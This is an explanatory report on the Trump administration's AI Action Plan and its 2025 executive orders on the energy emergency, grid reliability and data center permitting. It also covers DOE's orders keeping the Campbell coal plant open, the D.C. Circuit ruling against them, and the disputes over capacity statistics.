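# The Trump administration's AI Action Plan and executive orders on power for data centers

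## Why did the administration say that electricity limits the AI race, and what did its plan propose?

In 2025 President Donald Trump's administration made electricity part of United States policy on artificial intelligence (AI). On January 20, his first day back in office, Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156 (the emergency declaration). On April 8 he signed Executive Order 14262 (the grid order), on making the electric grid reliable and keeping important power plants available. On July 23 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (the Action Plan), and Trump signed Executive Order 14318 (the permitting order) to speed up federal permits for data centers.

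The administration argued that AI data centers need more electricity than the US grid can readily supply, and that China is adding power plants much faster than the United States. It concluded that a power shortage could make the United States lose its lead in AI. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others.

### Why AI data centers use so much power

A data center is a building full of computers, and those used for AI contain chips that run heavy workloads for long periods. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, that training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 calculations. To finish in a reasonable time, companies run hundreds of thousands of specialized chips at once. The chips draw less than half of the building's power, and cooling takes a large share of the rest. Answering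 users' questions takes more energy, though very little for each one. A 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds.

AI's power needs are growing because demand for computing has grown faster than chips have become more efficient. Engineers once cut a chip's power needs by shrinking its transistors and lowering the voltage. That stopped working in the mid-2000s, when lower voltages began to cause too much leakage and noise, according to *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Chips still become roughly 40% more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but the power needed to train a leading model has doubled annually. The first phase of a Meta data center due in early 2028 will need 1.7 gigawatts (GW), about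 as much as Seattle uses at its peak. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Gigawatts measure capacity, the most power a plant can produce at one moment. Generation is the energy it produces over time, usually measured in kilowatt-hours. The two can follow quite different trends, and several of the administration's claims depend on which one a reader has in mind.

### Who decides, and what binds them

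No single authority runs the US electricity system. The Department of Energy (DOE), a cabinet department under Secretary Chris Wright, answers to the president. It funds research, guarantees loans and can order a power plant to run in an emergency. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Congress placed it inside DOE as an independent commission. The president nominates its members, the Senate confirms them, and they decide by vote.

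In much of the country, a grid operator runs the transmission system and the power market under rules that FERC approves. The largest, PJM, covers all or part of thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois. States hold most of the remaining authority. They approve new power plants and most new lines, set the retail rates households pay, and often decide how much capacity a utility must have. A president can give orders to DOE but has less control over FERC and cannot command state utility commissions.

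Executive orders work within those boundaries. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains that the president uses them to require executive branch officials to take or stop some action. The officials must obey, but an order gives them no power that Congress has not already granted. Trump included that limit in both the emergency declaration, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (Federal Register, 2025), and the grid order, *Strengthening the Reliability and Security of the United States Electric Grid* (White House, 2025). Agencies must carry out both "consistent with applicable law" and within the money that Congress provides. Neither creates a right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

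The Action Plan lists its proposals under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and an official can ignore one without disobeying an order. E&E News' *White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid* counted 90 actions that agencies "should take". In January 2026, the House Science Committee still called them "policy recommendations" and asked which mattered most in its *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a hearing meant to inform future legislation. A recommendation takes effect only when a president, an agency, FERC or Congress acts on it. Trump acted on the plan's permitting proposals within hours, through the permitting order, but he signed no order for its grid proposals.

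### How AI entered the argument

Trump's emergency declaration does not mention AI or name China, although it refers repeatedly to "hostile foreign actors". In it, Trump described a "precariously inadequate and intermittent energy supply" and an unreliable grid, and warned that high demand for energy "to power the next generation of technology" would make matters worse. Most of the text concerns oil, gas, minerals and fuel prices. Reporters nonetheless saw the connection to AI at once. E&E News' *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense* presented the needs of a booming technology industry as one of the two main grounds for the emergency.

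In the April grid order, Trump explicitly attributed an "unprecedented surge in electricity demand" to technological advances, "including the expansion of artificial intelligence data centers", and to a rise in domestic manufacturing. Another order signed that day, on coal, called for a report on regions where coal-powered infrastructure could support AI data centers, according to the American Public Power Association's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders Focused on Reliability, Coal Generation*. The grid order still did not mention China, and its stated concern was reliability.

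In January the administration had treated electricity as a general supply concern, but by July it presented electricity as a condition of beating China. On the official summary page for *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House opens the infrastructure section by claiming that AI is the first digital service to require "vastly greater energy generation than we have today". It adds that American capacity has "stagnated since the 1970s" while China has expanded its grid quickly, and concludes that America's "path to AI dominance" depends on reversing that trend.

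In a speech that afternoon, Trump told technology executives that China had added 11 times as much generating capacity as the United States in the last year of the Biden presidency, according to the transcript in Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*. He said that AI companies needed "double what we produce right now for everything" and promised that the United States would add "at least as much electric capacity as China". The transcript includes no year for the promise, but E&E News' *Trump’s AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid* reported it as a promise for 2025.

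### The four recommendations for the grid

The plan's section on the grid is about a page long and has four items. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces them in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

The White House first wanted to stabilize the existing grid by preventing the "premature decommissioning" of critical power plants and drawing on backup generators when demand peaks. It also wanted every part of the grid to comply with nationwide standards for resource adequacy, which means having enough generating capacity for peak demand with a margin for failures. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act lets FERC enforce reliability standards, but Congress expressly withheld the power to set and enforce standards for adequacy. States, utilities and grid operators choose their own targets, so a binding national standard would probably need a new law.

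The plan next proposed getting more out of existing grid equipment. Better management software and upgraded wires can let the grid carry more electricity along the same routes, which avoids a long dispute over a new one. The White House also proposed that large power consumers manage their use during critical periods. A data center might pause some of its work or switch to its own generators for the few hours a year when the grid is under the most strain.

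On new supply, the plan prioritizes the interconnection of "reliable, dispatchable power sources". Interconnection covers the studies, upgrades and agreements that a plant needs before it can join the grid. Dispatchable plants, such as gas, coal or hydropower, are those that an operator can turn up or down on request. The White House added three sources at "the technological frontier": enhanced geothermal, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion. Wind, solar and batteries are not mentioned. The same item calls for reforming power markets so that investors' earnings reflect what the grid needs to stay stable. In most of the country, that would mean new market rules, which grid operators propose and FERC accepts or rejects.

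The last item is, in effect, a proposal to write another plan, a "strategic blueprint" for the energy landscape of the 21st century. The White House did not say who would write it or by when, and its content repeats the earlier items: stabilize the grid, optimize it, then expand it.

None of the four items has a lead agency. Many other items in the Action Plan do, with openings such as "Led by DOE" or "Led by DOC through NIST", although the permitting items also lack one. AGORA's copy of the text, which leaves out the introduction and footnotes, does not mention FERC. FERC's absence is striking because the plan aims to speed interconnection and reform power markets, which fall largely within FERC's authority. E&E News found it unclear how parts of the plan would work in practice.

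### Has American capacity stagnated since the 1970s?

The plan's claim that US energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s is not literally true for electricity. US generating capacity rose from about 580 GW in 1980 to more than 1,100 GW in the early 2020s, according to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal statistics agency for energy. Generation did stagnate, but only from the 2000s. It grew from about 2.3 trillion kilowatt-hours in 1980 to about 4.2 trillion in 2007, then barely changed for some fifteen years. Read more generously, the claim means that growth slowed in the 1970s, which is true. Electricity use had been rising by around 7% a year before the oil crisis of 1973.

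Ostrovsky points out that demand for electricity was also flat, and that prices, after inflation, have stayed roughly level since the early 2000s. If the country had wanted more power and failed to build it, prices should have risen. The flat years are therefore weak evidence that Americans cannot build power plants, but they do mean that the industry is out of practice. Anthropic, an AI developer with an interest in cheap and plentiful power, made this point in 2025, saying that demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades and that the energy system was not used to faster growth.

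### The comparison with China

The administration was right about the gap with China, and Trump's promise to close it failed by a wide margin if it applied to 2025. US developers added 53 GW that year, the most since 2002, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reported from official data that Chinese capacity rose 16.1% to 3,890 GW, which implies an increase of about 540 GW, or ten times the American figure. The two counts are not exactly comparable, because the EIA's covers only utility-scale plants and includes batteries, but adjusting for those differences would not close a tenfold gap.

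Most of the Chinese increase came from solar and wind, which the Action Plan leaves out. pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) reports 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, together about four-fifths of the total. But China's fossil fuel additions alone were still larger than US additions of every kind. In Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026), thermal capacity, mostly coal, grew 6% to just over 1,500 GW, which implies an increase of roughly 85 GW.

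Capacity figures somewhat overstate China's electricity supply. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of its capacity at the end of 2025 but produced only 22% of its electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). The average Chinese power plant also ran for 312 fewer hours than the year before, so capacity grew faster than generation.

Trump has not been consistent about China's lead in electricity. His administration made it a central argument in July 2025, but that December he called a report that China had more than double the generating capacity of the United States "WRONG" (Schemmel, 2025, *Trump says every AI plant being built in US will be self-sustaining*, Fox News). Official figures show that China has about three times as much capacity as the United States.

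### Will power limit American AI?

Forecasts show steep growth in data centers' demand for electricity but differ widely on the amount. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, projected in 2026 that data centers could use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% or 5%, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Making Flexibility Bankable* (2026). Anthropic expected the US AI sector to need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. Ostrovsky extends the current trend to 100 GW for AI data centers by the end of the decade. By comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. Even 100 GW running around the clock would equal about a fifth of present US generation, far less than the doubling that Trump described. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* attributes the spread in such estimates to the many factors that are hard to predict,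 including chip design, better algorithms and how widely businesses adopt AI.

CSIS sees electricity supply as the bottleneck on American dominance in AI. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's research institute DRI, reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellations. Transformers once took 24 to 30 months to arrive and now take four or five years. China is the largest producer of this equipment.

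Other analysts think the problem is smaller, or lies elsewhere. Epoch AI titled a December 2025 newsletter "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?", and Ostrovsky says US supply will "probably" keep up. The main reason is that power costs little compared with the chips it runs, so a company that can afford the chips can pay a high price for electricity or build its own supply. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days with on-site gas turbines, although nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby Memphis neighborhoods then spiked.

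If data centers partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the existing grid would have room for another 76 GW. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing a Duke University report, gives a similar figure of roughly 100 GW that could connect with no new power supply. Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already be cutting their use at peak times if it were easy.

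Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country has the electricity data centers need but has trouble delivering it to them. The NYU evidence fits this account better than the Action Plan's, since a missing transformer holds up a project no matter how many power plants the country has. If this account is right, the plan's less prominent proposals, to use existing lines more fully and make consumption more flexible, would do more in the next few years than competing with China over generating capacity.

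China's advantage in electricity has not yet given it the lead in AI. In the Action Plan, the White House called America the global leader in data center construction, computing hardware and models. Trump said in July 2025 that the United States was ahead "very substantially". According to a transcript from Senate Democrats (2026), he said a year later that it was "leading China by a lot", while still asking for double the electricity. Power shortages clearly delay particular projects and raise their cost, but the stronger claim that they will decide the race rests on a forecast.

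### The dispute over wind, solar and Grain Belt Express

Critics accused the administration of causing the power shortage it complained about. On the day the plan came out, the clean-energy campaign group Climate Power said in a statement, *Losing the AI Race*, that Trump's tax law and executive orders had stopped wind, solar and battery projects "dead in their tracks". The law, signed on July 4, phased out tax credits for wind and solar power. In January Trump had also suspended new federal approvals for wind projects, and the emergency declaration defines "energy" to include oil, gas, coal, uranium, geothermal heat and hydropower, but not wind or sunlight.

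"Dead in their tracks" was an exaggeration, since developers added 27 GW of solar and 15 GW of batteries in 2025. For 2026 they planned 86 GW of new capacity, 93% of it solar, batteries and wind, and 6.3 GW of it natural gas. Such plans tend to slip. The EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from* (August 2025) listed 64 GW for that year, 11 GW more than developers finished. Still, the figures support the critics' main point, which is about speed. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania estimates that a solar project takes 18 to 24 months and that most alternatives, including gas, take 3 to 15 years. Most of the sources that can be built in time for a data center opening in 2027 are therefore ones the administration disfavors.

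The administration's defenders reply that a gigawatt of solar is worth less than a gigawatt of gas. The American Energy Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, argues that data centers run day and night and that their developers want power that does not depend on the weather. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes that gas plants typically run for much more of the year than solar farms, so equal capacities can yield very different amounts of electricity. Batteries help, but most run down after a few hours.

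This is a sound argument for building dispatchable plants but a weaker one for discouraging other kinds. In 2025 US gas capacity grew by 5.7 GW, nuclear capacity barely grew, and coal capacity shrank by 4.4 GW, according to North American Clean Energy. US solar panels produce on average about a quarter of their maximum output and an efficient gas plant about 60%, so the year's new solar would still generate roughly twice as much electricity as the new gas. Trump wrote in the grid order that the grid "must utilize all available power generation resources", but he added a preference for those with secure fuel supplies.

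DOE's decision on Grain Belt Express is harder to defend. On July 23, 2025, the day the Action Plan appeared, DOE cancelled a conditional commitment to guarantee up to $4.9 billion in loans for the project, a high-voltage line that would carry power, much of it from wind, from Kansas to states farther east. The developer, Invenergy, said it would continue with private money, so the decision made the line harder to finance but did not block it. The argument for dispatchable power has little bearing on a transmission line, which can carry electricity from any source and lets one region help another during a shortage. DOE did not rely on that argument, and said instead that the project was unlikely to meet the conditions for the guarantee and that federal support for it was not critical.

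## What powers did the energy emergency give, and was it lawful to keep power plants open?

The January 2025 emergency declaration gave the administration little new legal power; Trump mostly told agencies to make fuller use of emergency powers they already had. DOE's orders to keep old power plants open rest on a different law, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary act whether or not the president has declared an emergency. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that DOE had exceeded its authority under that law in its first order for a Michigan coal plant. DOE asked for a rehearing, and in November it ordered the same plant to stay open for another three months.

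### What the declaration told agencies to do

Under the National Emergencies Act, a president who declares an emergency can use certain powers in other laws, but must name the ones he means to use. According to the text in the Federal Register, Trump named only one, a military construction power that he made available to the Army Corps of Engineers to fix weaknesses in the armed forces' energy supply.

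Otherwise, Trump told agencies to find and use "any lawful emergency authorities available to them" to speed up energy projects. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for building in rivers and wetlands, has regulations that allow a shortened review when delay would endanger life, destroy property or cause sudden and serious economic hardship. Similarly, under the Endangered Species Act, agencies normally consult wildlife officials before they approve a project that might harm a protected species, but in an emergency they can consult informally, act, and complete the formal process afterwards. He told agencies to use both procedures for energy projects as far as the law permits, and gave them 30 days to list projects that might qualify.

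Trump did not authorize agencies to take private land for energy projects or to direct private industry under the Defense Production Act. An agency that thought either step necessary had to send him a recommendation.

The declaration's definition of energy omits wind, solar and batteries. This also affects transmission, because Trump defined "generation" as using one of the listed energy sources to make electricity and carrying that electricity away from the plant. Emergency treatment is therefore available for a power line from a gas plant but apparently not for one from a wind farm.

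A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Trump renewed this one in January 2026. Congress can also end an emergency by passing a joint resolution. Senate Democrats forced a vote on such a resolution in February 2025 and lost, 47 to 52. If Congress had passed it, Trump could have vetoed it.

In May 2025, fifteen states asked a federal judge in Washington State to stop agencies from issuing emergency permits under the declaration. According to the Climate Litigation Database, they argue that Trump told agencies to shorten reviews in circumstances that do not legally count as an emergency. The Washington State Attorney General says agencies had previously used these procedures in real emergencies, such as hurricanes and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. According to the states' complaint, quoted in UConn (2026), the Army Corps emailed Connecticut officials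 on February 13, 2025, to say that it intended to set up emergency permitting across New England.

The administration calls the states' claims of harm "speculative", according to Farah's *Blue states urge court not to end lawsuit against Trump energy emergency* (2026). It has asked the judge to dismiss the case, and that request was still pending in July 2026, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Energy Emergency Executive Order*.

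### What the grid order added

The emergency declaration does not mention section 202(c), but Trump's grid order of April 8, 2025 does.

Trump told DOE to speed up its section 202(c) process for when a grid operator expects to have to cut off some customers to prevent a complete grid failure. Power plants could then quickly get permission to run at maximum output, which pollution limits might otherwise forbid. DOE had long used the law in much the same way.

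DOE also had to develop a single method for measuring reserve margins across the regions whose bulk power systems FERC regulates. A reserve margin is the capacity a region has beyond its expected peak demand. Since some plants will not be available at the peak, DOE had to credit each type of plant according to its past performance in similar conditions. A solar farm would get little credit for a winter evening, and gas plants would get less because of past failures in extreme cold. Trump gave DOE 30 days to develop the method and 90 days to publish it with the results.

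The most far-reaching instruction concerned plants that were about to close. Trump told the energy secretary to set up a protocol for identifying the plants critical to each region's reliability and to use every available legal means, including section 202(c), to retain them. The secretary was to stop any such plant above 50 megawatts from leaving the grid, or from switching fuels if the switch would reduce its credited capacity. Most coal plants are well above that threshold. But Trump limited the instruction to what the law allows, which left open whether section 202(c) allowed DOE to block a planned retirement.

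### DOE's projection for 2030

DOE published its study on July 7, 2025, the grid order's deadline. It simulated the grid hour by hour under the weather of twelve past years. DOE assumed that by 2030 peak demand would grow by about 100 GW, half of it from data centers. It also assumed that 104 GW of existing capacity would close and that developers would add 209 GW, of which only 22 GW would be dispatchable.

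On those assumptions, DOE projected that annual outage hours would rise a hundredfold, from about 8 to more than 800. Keeping every old plant open would prevent most of that increase, but outage hours would still reach about 270, more than thirty times today's level. DOE cited the hundredfold figure when it extended its order for the Michigan coal plant in November 2025, according to WTMA, a South Carolina radio station.

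Critics, including the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, objected mainly to how DOE treated new supply. DOE counted only the projects most certain to go ahead, such as those already under construction, and few plants planned for the end of the decade had reached that stage by 2025. Yet it assumed that owners would close plants as announced, even as shortages grew. In practice, higher prices would persuade some owners to keep their plants open and some developers to build more.

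The pace of construction since then supports the critics. If developers finish the plants they planned for 2026, they will have built in two years two-thirds of DOE's total for 2030. Most of this is solar and batteries, which help less in a long winter cold spell, so DOE's concern about dispatchable power remains reasonable. But the hundredfold increase is better read as what would happen if nobody responded to a growing shortage, rather than as a forecast. DOE acknowledged in the study that detailed engineering work by regions and utilities would improve on its analysis.

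### The Campbell coal plant

DOE acted without waiting for the study. The J.H. Campbell plant, near Grand Rapids, Michigan, can produce up to 1,420 megawatts, according to *DOE 202(c) Order No. 202-26-22*. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, announced in 2021 that it would close the plant on May 31, 2025, fifteen years before the end of its design life. The closure was part of a plan to save customers $600 million through 2040, Canary Media reported. Michigan's utility regulator and MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, both approved the plan.

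On May 23, 2025, eight days before the plant was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered MISO and the company to keep it available for 90 days. Congress introduced the 90-day limit on such orders in 2015 out of a "need for restraint", according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank that filed a brief against DOE. But the law does not limit the number of renewals. Wright has renewed the order six times, most recently through February 12, 2027, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026).

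DOE based its case partly on how often the Midwestern grid came under strain. MISO issued alerts on at least 40 of the 69 days between June 11 and August 18, 2025, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders*. DOE also cited a survey by MISO and state regulators that projected a shortfall of 1.4 GW in 2027 and 8.2 GW by 2030. Wright added in the Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-39* that a closed coal unit would probably be hard to restart because of staffing, contracts and permits. That is a good reason to decide before a plant closes, but it does not show that the region needs the plant.

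DOE's best evidence comes from the winter of 2026. Campbell supplied more than 650 megawatts every day from January 21 to February 1, during severe storms, a DOE spokeswoman said in PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). She said the emergency orders for Campbell and other plants had "prevented blackouts and likely saved hundreds of lives". The output shows that the plant was useful, but to support the claim about blackouts, DOE would have to show that MISO could not have replaced those 650 megawatts from other plants, imports or customers willing to cut their use. Environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell ever prevented an outage. Howland (2026), in *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs*, wrote that some of the plants under DOE orders ran when the grid was tight and may have contributed to reliability.

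### What it cost to keep Campbell open

Keeping Campbell open had cost about $259 million by September 2026, according to financial filings that PBS News cited. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026) puts the cost at $642,000 a day, or nearly $58 million for each 90-day order. Earthjustice represents opponents of the orders, but it took the figures from the company's filings. By November, the company said it had spent more than $300 million, according to Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026).

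The company's lawyer gave a much lower figure in court in May 2026, a net cost of $43 million, according to Canary Media. The figure may be lower because the lawyer subtracted items such as money the company had already recovered. Consumers Energy did not fight the orders, but joined the case to protect its right to pass the costs on to customers. FERC had already accepted the company's proposal for dividing those costs among MISO's customers in its *Order on Complaint* (2025).

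The Department of Energy maintains in *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) that the latest order "reduces energy costs". An additional plant can lower wholesale prices when supplies are tight, but customers would save money overall only if the savings from lower prices exceeded $600,000 a day.

Keeping old plants open may also discourage new ones. A lawyer for the environmental groups told the court that an old plant with no clear closing date makes planning difficult and "crowds out other investment", according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Grid operators such as MISO hold auctions, and developers take high prices in them as a sign that the region needs more capacity. If DOE keeps old plants in the market, prices may stay too low to attract new ones, which would work against the administration's aim of adding supply for data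 centers.

### Why the court ruled against DOE

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). The central dispute was over the meaning of "emergency". Section 202(c) lets the secretary act in wartime, or when he determines that an emergency exists because of "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy", a shortage of electricity or generating facilities, or "other causes".

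According to Utility Dive, DOE argued that an emergency need not be imminent or unexpected. The law's wording gives this some support, since "sudden" describes an increase in demand, not a shortage. But under this reading, almost any forecast of tight supply could justify an order. At the hearing in May 2026, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what would keep the law from being "carte blanche for a very interested energy secretary". The government's lawyer replied that DOE needs substantial evidence for each order, but conceded that "the statute is open-ended".

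On September 11 the three judges ruled unanimously against DOE. Pillard wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that section 202(c) applies only when DOE identifies a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply. The risk must also call for immediate action "by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states".

Pillard based part of her reasoning on the law's structure. Section 202(a) helps states and utilities plan together through voluntary regional bodies. Section 202(b) lets FERC order a plant to connect and sell power, but only when a state or utility asks. Section 202(c), which lets DOE act on its own, comes after both, so she inferred that Congress meant it as a last resort.

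Pillard also relied on the states' almost century-old authority over power plants. States are therefore mainly responsible for resource adequacy, and they may weigh it against other goals, including climate policy. On DOE's reading, the secretary could choose his preferred power sources in any state and bypass the state's planning. Until 2025, she wrote, the federal government had used section 202(c) for short-term crises such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather.

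DOE's evidence did not meet this standard. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the judges found that DOE had pointed to "the mere possibility of an electricity supply shortfall" without specifying how likely or severe it might be, or when and where it would happen. States still have time to address a deficit projected for 2027 or 2030.

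The court did not base its decision on Trump's national emergency. Pillard does not mention it in the opening of her opinion, where she sets out the court's reasons. Section 202(c) requires the energy secretary to find an emergency of the kind it describes, and a president's declaration under another law cannot by itself meet that requirement. The ruling therefore leaves the declaration in force.

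### What happened after the ruling

The ruling left Campbell open because the judges struck down only the May 2025 order, which had expired that August, and by September 2026 the plant was running under the sixth order. On the day of the ruling, Michigan and other opponents asked DOE to reconsider the sixth order. DOE did not act in time, which counts as a denial and allows them to go to court, and it issued a notice to that effect on October 15, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

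On October 26 DOE asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had wrongly required it to defer to the states. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request. They said the ruling limits DOE "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. The court had not announced a decision by mid-November, and the case could still go to the Supreme Court.

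Wright issued the seventh Campbell order on November 13, again justifying it by the need to prevent blackouts. *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026) slightly overstates the case in calling this defiance of the court, because the judges had not ruled on the later orders and a request for rehearing normally delays a ruling's formal effect. The new order will still probably fail if the panel's reading of the law survives, unless DOE has much more specific evidence than it had in 2025.

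That reading also threatens DOE's orders for other plants. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists Centralia in Washington State, Craig in Colorado, and F.B. Culley and R.M. Schahfer in Indiana. DOE has also kept open a coal plant in Florida and the Eddystone oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes the orders, estimates that they have cost customers more than $600 million, over half of it for Campbell.

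Opponents have also challenged other coal plant orders in the D.C. Circuit, where later panels must follow the Campbell ruling unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. DOE could still order plants to run during a storm or another immediate crisis, and it could delay a retirement if it identified a specific and serious shortage that the states could not deal with in time.

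## How does the data center permitting order work, and what has come of it?

In the permitting order of July 23, 2025, Trump told federal agencies to speed up approvals for large AI data centers and the power equipment they need. By late 2026, the first data centers had joined a federal program for coordinating permits, the Army Corps of Engineers had made a small change to one water permit, and the Department of Energy and the Army had chosen developers for several federal sites. Most of the projects on federal land were still in leasing, permitting or planning.

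### Which projects qualify

The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. The order also applies to the equipment and infrastructure these data centers depend on, which it calls "covered components", and to the factories that make those components.

A data center or component project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, if it protects national security, or if the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it. Any data center that meets the order's definition already adds more than 100 megawatts, so the other three criteria matter mainly for components, such as a pipeline or a transformer factory. A 60-megawatt AI data center apparently cannot qualify, because the secretaries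 can designate only projects that fit one of the two definitions.

The power equipment includes transmission lines, gas pipelines, substations, transformers, switchgear, gas turbines, and coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment. Trump added "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources". The phrase is unusual, since baseload plants run steadily and dispatchable plants adjust to demand. It leaves out wind and solar, according to *Watt's Next?*, an analysis from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, although new transmission lines would help them too.

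### The tools in the order

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. Granting a permit, leasing land and lending money can all count as major actions. The fullest study, an environmental impact statement, must normally be finished within two years, and a shorter environmental assessment within one. An agency can skip both if its action falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions it has found normally have no significant effect. Trump gave agencies ten days to identify existing exclusions that might help data centers, so that other agencies could adopt them. He also told the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, to coordinate new ones.

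Trump also tried to limit when federal aid triggers a NEPA review. Congress had already exempted loans, grants and similar aid if the agency lacks sufficient control over how the recipient uses the money. Under the order, agencies presume they lack that control when federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost. Congress did not set that threshold, so a court could still find that an agency covering less than half had enough control for the project to need a review.

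Under FAST-41, a program Congress created in 2015, a lead agency sets dates for each federal review and permit a large project needs and posts them on a public dashboard. The environmental standards stay the same, but agencies have to justify missing a date, and opponents have two years to sue instead of the usual six. The Permitting Council, which runs the program, can first list a data center as a "transparency project", which makes its schedule public, and then move it to full coverage if eligible.

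Trump gave other agencies narrower tasks:

- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to revise air, water, chemical and cleanup rules that affect qualifying projects, and find contaminated sites that developers could reuse.
- Once Interior and DOE had identified sites, agencies had to consult wildlife officials about ten years of common construction work together, instead of project by project.
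- The Army Corps had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit, which approves a category of minor work in rivers and wetlands in advance.
- Interior and DOE had to offer sites on their land, and the Defense Department could lease land on military bases.
- The Commerce Department had to launch a program of financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output.

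Like the earlier orders, this one works within existing law and budgets, so the Commerce program came with no new money, and any new tax break would need an act of Congress.

### How the order compares with the Action Plan and Biden's order

Most of these ideas also appear in the Action Plan, where the White House went further than in the order. In the plan, the White House recommended making all data centers and related energy projects eligible for FAST-41, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It also wanted a nationwide water permit that required no advance notice to the Army Corps and covered sites "consistent with the size of a modern AI data center", FedScoop's *Energy agenda for Trump AI plan* reported. In the order, Trump asked the Corps only to review whether a special permit was needed.

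Trump also revoked an order that President Joe Biden had signed on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. That order, the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), used several of the same tools. Biden told DOE and the Defense Department to each look for at least three sites to lease for leading AI data centers. He also asked agencies for new categorical exclusions and set a goal of issuing all construction permits for those sites by the end of 2025.

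Trump dropped conditions that Biden had placed on developers building on federal land. Biden had required them to match their consumption hour by hour with new clean power, which included wind, solar, nuclear, and gas plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. They also had to pay for the transmission lines they needed, follow federal security standards, and cooperate with the government in testing their AI models for national security risks. Hourly matching would have been difficult for a large data center by Biden's target date of 2027, so dropping it probably made the sites easier to develop. It also removed the main protection against higher emissions in Biden's order.

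The two orders also differ in scope. Biden concentrated on federal sites, while Trump extended most of the permitting help to private land.

### An invented example

A planned 300-megawatt AI data center with its own gas plant, at a total cost of $4 billion, would qualify under the order on size alone.

On private land, the data center needs no general federal approval. NEPA applies only if the company needs something from a federal agency, such as a permit or money. If construction would fill 0.4 acres of wetland, the company can use the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' nationwide permit for commercial developments, which has a half-acre limit. If it would fill two acres, the company would need an individual permit with its own environmental review. In fiscal year 2024, the Corps took an average of 55 days to process a notice under its nationwide permits and 253 days for a standard individual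 permit, according to its *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026). The gas plant also needs an air permit, usually from a state agency, and may need the state's approval to be built.

Suppose the company also receives a federal loan guarantee of $1.5 billion. This is 37.5% of the project's cost, so the lending agency would presume that the guarantee needs no NEPA review. If the guarantee were $2.4 billion, or 60%, the agency could not rely on the presumption and would have to judge how much control it had over the project. The permit to fill two acres of wetland would still need a review in either case, because the presumption covers only the funding.

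If the company builds on a DOE site instead, the lease is a federal action, so DOE would have to consider the effects of the data center and the gas plant under NEPA even if the project received no federal money. It would also have to consider endangered species and historic sites. DOE could hardly justify a categorical exclusion for a gas plant of this size, but a FAST-41 timetable and the joint wildlife consultation could save time. The state air permit and the half-acre wetland limit would not change.

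A DOE site can therefore require more federal review than private land. But the company gets a large site, often with power lines left from earlier industrial use, and a landlord that wants the project to succeed.

### What the permitting agencies have done

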